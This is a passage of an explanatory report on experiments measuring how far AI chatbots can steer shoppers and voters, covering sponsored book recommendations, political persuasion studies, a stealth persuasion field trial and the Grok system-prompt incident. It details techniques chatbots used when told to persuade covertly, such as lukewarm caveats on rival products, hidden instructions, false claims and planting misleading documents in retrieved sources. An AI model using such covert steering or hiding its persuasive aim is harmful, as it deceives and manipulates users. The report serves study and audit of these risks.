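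The first experiment, in January 2026, had three groups. One used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top of the results. Another talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time, put the sponsored one first and described all five neutrally. For the third group, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

In the second experiment, in February, the chatbot tried to persuade two groups. One group got a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product. For the other group, the researchers told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

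| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
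| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Persuasion raised the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, which means it changed the choice of about one shopper in three. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and found no significant differences between the models. In the flight test, by contrast, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast differed widely. A likely reason is that the book prompt left models much less discretion than the flight prompt did. Promoting one decent novel over another is also less obviously harmful than selling someone an overpriced ticket.

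### Why placement did little and persuasion did much

Moving the sponsored book to the front of the chatbot's list added 4.4 points over the search page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Position matters more when people stop looking before the end of a list, but this one had only five books, few enough for a reader to look at them all. The neutral descriptions also gave no reason to prefer the first book to the fourth, and people choosing a novel usually have their own tastes.

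Position may matter even less when AI agents shop for people. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that these agents inspect more listings than human shoppers do. A low position hurts a listing less with them, although some agents tend to skip the middle of the list. A sponsor may influence such an agent more through the product description than through a higher position.

The chatbots told to persuade changed what they wrote about every book. Salvi and colleagues sorted their techniques into six ways of promoting a book and five ways of disparaging one, then had three AI models look for them in all 1,207 persuasive conversations. They counted a technique only when all three models agreed it was present. In the openly persuasive condition without labels, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and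 appealed to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often. Plainly false claims were rare, at 3 points.

The techniques associated with readers choosing sponsored books mostly presented the unsponsored books less favorably. The strongest was attaching caveats to the unsponsored books. With other techniques held equal, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot did this to every unsponsored book and no sponsored one than if it treated both kinds alike. The difference was 19 points for describing the unsponsored books perfunctorily and 12 points for tailoring the pitch for the sponsored book to the reader. These are correlations, since the models chose their own techniques and may have used more of them on wavering readers.

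If the pattern is causal, the steering would be hard to spot. Dana might be suspicious if a chatbot raved about magnesium capsules, but she would be less likely to notice that it gave the capsules four sentences and melatonin half a sentence.

Chatbots told to be subtle tailored their pitch less and described the other books more fully, and their success rate fell by about 20 points. An operator that wants to avoid detection may therefore have to give up some sales, though people who talked to these chatbots still chose sponsored books far more often than those who got neutral descriptions.

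### What people noticed

The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. The score is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. In the openly persuasive condition without labels, more than three-quarters of participants noticed nothing. The other 22.3% were usually right about what was being promoted, since 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 17.9% in the table.

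The same scoring may understate how much the labelled group noticed. Someone who read every "Sponsored" label but didn't consider open promotion a form of bias would score zero. The 35.1% is a better measure of how much people felt the chatbot was steering them than of whether they saw the labels.

The labels and the warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, because the published margins of error allow for anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. The comparison is also between people from February and people from January, who were not randomly assigned to the two groups, although the researchers recruited both in the same way. Even a 12-point reduction would cancel only about a third of the effect of persuasion.

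Salvi and colleagues suggest that people understood the label as a fact about the book but didn't apply it to what the chatbot was telling them. A label on a separate box covers everything the sponsor has paid for, but in a conversation it covers only one book, while the sponsor's influence also extends to the lukewarm descriptions of the other four. The label didn't change those descriptions, and some chatbots even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A more innocent explanation is that a reader who likes the sound of a sponsored novel may see the label, understand it and reasonably not care.

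Labels can still change how people feel about a chatbot. Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their messages and worked a matching product into its answers (*GenAI Advertising*, 2024, later published as *Ads That Talk Back*). Each of the 179 participants used one of three versions: no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads with a disclosure in the corner of the screen. People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the answers without ads. Those who saw the disclosure found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

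Despite the disclosure, 49.15% of participants noticed no ads. This estimate is rough because the sample was apparently small (the percentage matches 29 of 59 people). Very few participants clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about its advertising. This suggests that a chatbot should at least answer truthfully when a user asks whether someone has paid for a recommendation.

The two experiments are consistent with each other because Tang and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot, while Salvi's team measured what people chose. A label could plausibly reduce trust in a chatbot to some extent and still leave most of the sponsor's sales intact.

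### A book or a dollar

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. Depending on the group, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuaded readers really wanted their books, since people whom the chatbot had merely pushed into a choice should have taken the dollar more often.

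But the average book cost $7.40, and in every group most people gave theirs up for a dollar. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. The persuaded readers valued their books about as little as the others did. People are presumably easier to steer when they barely care about a purchase than when they have been saving up for it.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along. They may not have known that the chatbot had been arguing for the sponsored books, or they may have reacted to the word "manipulation" in a researcher's explanation.

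### From e-books to real advertising

ChatGPT's ad box looks more like the placement conditions than the persuasion ones. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds a similar pattern of labelled, separate ads in the major AI assistants' official documentation. The 61.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about the chatbots most people use today. It applies better to a shop's own assistant or an AI sales agent such as OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, where an operator can tell the model to sell. A labelled agent is closest to the 55.5% condition, though its customers would already know whose agent they were talking to.

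The 61.2% figure is also not a sales rate, because everyone in the experiment had to choose a book and the chatbot only had to change which one. Real customers can leave without buying anything, and hardly anyone who saw SE Ranking's ChatGPT ads went on to sign up. The experiment measures how many purchases a chatbot can divert from one product to another, which matters a great deal to rival sellers, but it doesn't measure whether people would buy more in total.

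The random choice of sponsors could bias the estimate in either direction. A real advertiser would target readers who like its kind of book, which should make persuasion easier. But some of those readers would have bought the book anyway, so the chatbot would change fewer purchases. Trust could also build up over months of use, or wear off as people learn to recognise the pitch. Single sessions with a median length of 11 minutes can't show which would happen.

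The largest gap in the evidence is that these experiments don't show whether a chatbot can steer people into purchases that harm them. The flight experiments involved a $750 difference in fares but no human customers. The book experiment used human customers, who had almost nothing at stake. Someone who sees a $1,350 fare beside a $600 one may be much harder to persuade than someone choosing between two free novels.

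*The Illusion of Choice* comes closer to measuring harm because it used artificial decisions with a known right answer. The researchers planted misleading documents among the sources a model consulted and told the model to slant the evidence. This reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. But planting misleading documents goes well beyond ordinary advertising, and people doing an invented task can't draw on the experience and habits they bring to their own shopping.

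It is also unclear what an unsponsored answer should look like for comparison, because a chatbot can increase sales even without a sponsor. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. No sponsor was involved, but the summaries tended to be more positive than the reviews.

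None of these experiments counted real sales. A field trial could do so by randomly assigning a shop's visitors to an AI sales agent that promotes certain products, the same agent without the sales instruction, or the ordinary website. The shop would compare what each group bought and how much they paid. It would also need to follow them for a few months, because some persuaded customers might return their purchases or stop coming back.

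## How strongly can a chatbot change political views and actions when told to?

A political sponsor has a harder job than the supplement maker. Dana could buy magnesium capsules without changing her mind about anything important, but a party that wants her vote may have to change her view of a policy or a candidate and then get her to act on it. Researchers have tested chatbots at both changing views and prompting action, mostly with similar experiments.

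Suppose Dana signs up for a paid survey. She rates her agreement with a statement, such as "the government should raise the minimum wage", from 0 to 100. Software randomly assigns her to a chatbot instructed to argue for the statement or to one that discusses something unrelated to politics. After a few exchanges she rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings. The first rating shows who disagreed at the outset and lets the researchers adjust for each person's starting view. A conversation in which a chatbot openly argues for a position on a set topic is called overt persuasion.

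### Training and instructions matter more than size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest set of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with adults in the United Kingdom. The preprint lists 76,977 participants, but this seems to count some people more than once, because notes on the published version list 42,357. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points.

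The researchers then varied one feature at a time to see what made a chatbot more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply at each turn, open models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
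| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The team adapted the scoring model from preference training to pick the most persuasive reply. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion, instead of how much people would like it. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A sponsor could therefore build a strong persuader without help from a large AI company, though it would first need tens of thousands of conversations in which people had reported their opinions before and after.

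The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed, but nothing suggests it was trying to make the model better at politics. An ordinary update may have made the chatbot considerably more persuasive as a side effect.

Information about the user helped surprisingly little, even when it included age, ideology, party and the person's own explanation of their view. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. But any chatbot can adapt to what people write during a conversation, so Hackenburg's team measured only the benefit of knowing more in advance. They also didn't test a chatbot that had heard anything like Dana's three months of nightly confidences.

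### Facts, accurate or otherwise

Instructing the chatbot to use facts worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its exact strength is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.99.

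Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it rated 62% of claims as accurate when GPT-4o was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

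The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. If so, a sponsor with a good case would have little reason to lie.

A sponsor with a bad case might still persuade people. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Developers or operators can therefore reduce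 this problem if they choose to.

### Comparing models, and comparing them with advertisements

The benefit of facts also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments during 2025. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper state college tuition for illegal immigrants. They counted how many people took the chatbot's side after the conversation, so a 15-point effect means that 15 more people in every hundred took its side. This isn't comparable to 15 points on a 0–100 scale.

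The November experiment tested the four newest models. It compared a plain instruction to persuade with an instruction to use facts, the instruction Hackenburg's team had found most effective.

| Model | Overall effect (points) | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
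| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The models ranked similarly in the August experiment, with Claude first and Grok generally last. The overall figures have wide margins of error because the effects varied a lot by topic and by side, so the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is weak evidence that one is more persuasive than the other. Changing the instruction shifted GPT-5's effect by 9.4 points, more than the 6.9 points between the best and worst models. A sponsor would therefore do better to test its instructions on its chosen model than to rely on a ranking.

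Chen and colleagues also found that when chatbots cited sources and numbers, this had almost no association with opinion change, while urging people to do something, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association. That may be partly because chatbots suggest a phone call once someone has started to agree. They suggest that their results differ from those of Hackenburg's team because the newer models respond differently to the same instruction.

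No chatbot refused to argue its assigned side in the August experiment, and in November Claude refused once. The Claude model in the flight experiment had almost always declined to recommend payday lenders, so models seem much less likely to refuse political advocacy than to refuse to sell expensive loans to desperate people.

The August experiment also included a real campaign video advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. It moved 13.5 people in a hundred on immigration, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. The minimum wage video failed to play, so the researchers used a result from their earlier work, adjusted for differences between the samples. That gave 5.9 for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots were clearly more persuasive, but people also spent much more time with them, so the advertisement may have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

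### Voters during election campaigns

People may hold firmer views of a presidential candidate than of college tuition. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland before national elections. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, positive and fact-based.

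In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 0–100 scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, Polskie Radio reported. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Americans had been hearing about Trump for almost a decade, which may be why the chatbots' arguments moved them less.

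The researchers estimated that the American effects were roughly four times those of video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That estimate compares separate experiments with different participants, so it is probably less reliable than Chen and colleagues' direct comparison, in which chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of the advertisement on immigration.

David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, also changed how they said they would vote (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). He added that intentions are not votes. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. Hackenburg's team found similar persistence in Britain, where 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

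Even when told to stay truthful, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia. A sponsor on one side might therefore mislead voters more than its rival, even if both gave their chatbots the same instructions.

The AI persuaded participants in Lin's experiments even though they knew it would try to. Labeling written messages doesn't seem to reduce their persuasive effect much either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), political messages moved readers by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between readers told that the author was an AI and those told that the author was human.

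Warning people about a chatbot's political bias may reduce its influence more than telling them its text is AI-written. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. "Paid for by the other party" might therefore be a more useful label than "written by AI", though neither experiment tested a sponsor's label.

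### Debaters, canvassers and a very fast typist

Campaigns already pay people to persuade voters, so a sponsor will want to know whether a chatbot does it better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders in text conversations with British adults, without telling participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues.

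| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week to read up on the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 8 hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

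The last row uses a slightly different calculation, which put the AI 6.0 points ahead of the debaters before the coaching. The coaching narrowed the gap by about a third, but the debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point could easily be due to chance.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This supports the earlier finding that the number of claims matters, although changing the length and speed of messages may also have other effects. The result also suggests that the AI's individual arguments were no better than a good debater's.

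Participants were poor at noticing when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The canvassers were at a disadvantage because they normally talk to people face to face, where a chatbot's typing speed wouldn't help it. They also couldn't paste in prepared answers. These results apply more directly to campaigns that send text messages than to those that knock on doors.

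Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. A sponsor would therefore get much more from a conversation in the week before an election than from one the previous winter, unless it could repeat the conversation regularly.

### Signatures and donations

To test whether a chatbot can change people's actions as well as their opinions, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To count as signing, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. Unlike in Lin's experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its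 persuasive intent.

In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign the petition than people who had discussed an unrelated subject. In the second, which tried eight strategies designed to prompt action, the increase was 19.7 points, or about one extra signature for every five conversations. The control group hadn't discussed the petition before being asked to sign, so part of the increase may come from spending seven minutes thinking about the cause, and a leaflet might have achieved some of it.

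The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. But giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

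A likely explanation is that the two effects came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. Supporters had little room to move on an opinion scale, but many of them had not yet signed anything.

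This affects what a sponsor seeking votes or money should have its chatbot say, and to whom. If the sponsor chose a chatbot by measuring changes in opinion, it could pick one that persuades opponents over one that gets its own supporters to vote. AI companies that test whether their models are dangerously persuasive could make the same mistake, because a model that barely changes anyone's mind could still affect an election by raising turnout on one side.

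The gap between AI and human professionals was largest for donations. In the final experiment of the comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI used facts here about what a donation would achieve rather than about the cause in general. The ratio of "more than three times" in the paper's abstract is rough, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

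None of these experiments measured actual votes. The requests to sign a petition or give spare pence were small and came immediately after the conversation, whereas a vote may come weeks later and require a trip across town.

### What the researchers paid for

In all these experiments, the researchers had a willing audience, which a campaign can't count on. They recruited volunteers and paid most of them to talk to a chatbot about a subject the researchers had chosen. In the British experiments, participants had to exchange at least two messages, and most continued well beyond that, but they had set aside the time and had no other reason to be there. Nobody argued the other side, and the researchers usually measured opinions before participants could read the news or talk to a friend.

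This makes the results good evidence of how much a chatbot can influence people who talk to it, but poor evidence of how many people it would reach. Suppose a sponsor could message a million voters, and 1% of them were willing to discuss its policy for ten minutes. If the chatbot moved those 10,000 people by ten points, the average change across the million would be a tenth of a point. Doubling the chatbot's effect on each person would raise that average no more than getting another 10,000 of the voters to talk to it.

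That may be why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of comparable effects outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also argues that real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. But the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it sounds, because campaigns have little reason to publish their results and outsiders rarely see private conversations.

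A sponsor inside a general-purpose chatbot would have less trouble getting attention, since people like Dana already come back every night. But it would have to bring politics into conversations about sleep or dinner without driving users away. Researchers tried this in an eight-week field experiment.

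## Does political steering by a chatbot work in everyday use?

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. When a user asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it went on to discuss violence against white farmers and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The remarks stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to SpaceDaily.

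When Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball, users could see that something had gone wrong. An earlier change was easier to miss because it only left a name out. PolitiFact reports that in February 2025, users discovered that someone had altered Grok's answers about people who spread misinformation so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk.

### Who could steer an answer

A chatbot's owner has the most control because it can rewrite the system prompt or train the model to favour some arguments over others. A paying sponsor needs the operator's agreement. OpenAI says it keeps advertising out of ChatGPT's answers, but another operator could include paid statements about a tax policy as easily as paid statements about magnesium capsules.

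Many chatbots search the web for current information before they answer, so a campaign can try to influence them without anyone's agreement by publishing pages for them to find and repeat. When Anthropic (2026) tested two of its models on more than 600 questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of the questions.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

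Stealth persuasion means inserting undisclosed arguments into ordinary conversations when an opening arises. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using their own chatbot platform, which offered web search, voice and file uploads like commercial ones. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Those who already used another chatbot could import a summary of their preferences. Participants used the platform for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

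In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot in the stealth group (1,422 people) had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), regular cash payments to everyone without conditions. The control group (1,106) used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

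Velez and colleagues chose UBI because it should have been a favourable case for persuasion. Politicians rarely discuss it, which probably leaves many people without firm opinions, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. AI developers have also shown an interest in the policy.

The instruction told the model to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Suppose Dana opposed UBI and asked how to manage her rent on one income. The chatbot would help with the budget, then add that some people propose a guaranteed monthly payment, which could make a bad month less frightening. A second AI model checked whether such remarks sounded natural. If a remark in the last paragraph of a reply seemed forced, the software removed that paragraph before the user saw it.

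Few conversations gave the chatbot an opening to mention UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI, but it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

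| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Users' sense that it was biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

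The stealth effect passed the researchers' preregistered test only narrowly. Its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 SD, so the true effect could be almost nothing. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any single week and no clear sign that the influence built up. This is some evidence against the worry that a chatbot could gradually change a regular user's opinions with small remarks, at least over two months.

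People in the stealth group were also 0.11 SD less willing than the control group to keep using the platform or recommend it to a friend. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. All participants earned $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which may have kept dissatisfied users from leaving. A commercial chatbot might lose more of these users, or they might report dissatisfaction in a survey but keep using it as before.

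### Why the effect was so small

Many people in the stealth group never heard the argument, so the average for the whole group understates its effect on those who did. Velez and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the group's effect by the increase in the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side:

effect on people who heard the argument = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The increase was 51 percentage points among people who answered the final survey. The 60% figure is different because it counts any mention of UBI, including some that didn't argue the assigned side. For example, the chatbot often conceded the policy's benefits before criticising it. The correction also assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear the argument.

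The corrected effect, 0.07 SD, is still only about a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. If hearing the argument had worked as well as an overt conversation, the whole group would have moved by 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 SD. So the shortage of openings roughly halved the effect, and something else cut what remained by a factor of about five.

The models themselves were able to persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, one overt conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced option.

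Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion. Stealth conversations contained a median of 54 words about UBI, compared with 212 in the overt one. This fits the earlier experiments, in which chatbots persuaded people partly by supplying many claims quickly. More remarks also didn't clearly make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier chats to predict who would offer the most openings for them. The top third on this prediction had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

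Timing probably explains some of the gap as well. People in the overt group answered the questions right after their conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last seen a remark about UBI weeks earlier. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among people whose chats had offered an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. Recent openings weren't randomly assigned, so these figures are only suggestive.

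In the British experiments on overt persuasion, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. At that rate, an effect of 0.36 SD would shrink to about 0.14 SD, which is twice the corrected stealth effect rather than five times. Much of the ten-to-one ratio between the two headline results may therefore be due to when the researchers surveyed participants. A survey planned for four weeks later could have tested this, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was small.

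### What a determined company could do

Chatbots could be less persuasive in everyday use than in the experiment. The researchers paid participants to use the chatbot regularly, picked an issue on which opinions should move easily, and added features that encouraged conversations about economic topics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

On the other hand, the instruction was deliberately restrained. The researchers didn't train a model to persuade, although such training had made a small open model considerably more persuasive in earlier work, and they didn't give the chatbot biased sources. Participants had used it for only a month when it began making its arguments, and they had agreed to take part in a study that might expose them to persuasive information. A company could go further in each of these respects.

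Overt persuasion would also be easier to catch, since people recognised it far more readily, as the table shows. They may also like it less. The researchers took 437 messages that had led to a stealth remark and had a model answer them again under the overt instruction. They then scored both sets of answers with the kind of software developers use in preference training to predict which replies people prefer. The stealth replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

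Outsiders can also look for hidden persuasion without seeing the system prompt, because the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits that send a chatbot the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. An audit might miss an instruction that the operator applies only to certain users, since the auditor's accounts may not be among them.

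A one-point shift among chatbot users could change the result of a close vote if enough voters use the chatbot. Suppose 49.6% of voters favour a ballot measure. If every voter used the chatbot and one in a hundred switched from no to yes, the measure would pass with 50.6%. If only a quarter of voters used it, support would rise to 49.85% and the measure would still fail. The experiment's estimate of the shift is also too uncertain to show that stealth persuasion would change votes at all, since its margin of error runs from a 1.6-point loss to a 3.7-point gain.

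### Bias in help that the user asked for

If the user raises the subject, a chatbot can start steering right away. In a pilot on the same platform in July, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to a random half of the participants that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the rest a balanced account.

The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, about five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and was too small to detect after nine. The effect on one belief lasted longer. After eight weeks, people who had heard the one-sided case were still slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful. The pilot wasn't preregistered, but it suggests that the UBI remarks didn't have a weak effect because the instruction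 was hidden, since the chatbot concealed its aim in both cases and was more persuasive when the whole conversation was about the subject.

Biased writing assistants can also shift users' views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts leaned that way, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, found similar shifts on other issues in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Most participants didn't notice the bias.

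In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), Democrats and Republicans consulted a liberal, conservative or neutral model while forming opinions on political topics and dividing up a city budget. People tended to move towards the model's side, even when it was the opposite of their own.

A model may favor one side without being told to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with ordinary models that weren't instructed to persuade. About 20% of Donald Trump's supporters reduced their support for him. That figure compares people before and after a conversation, so the model's bias may not account for all of it.

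Everyday use gives a chatbot few opportunities for political steering, but these experiments created them by choosing the participants' task. How far the results apply to real elections depends on how often people bring up politics with a chatbot themselves.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing, according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations rose by about 20%.

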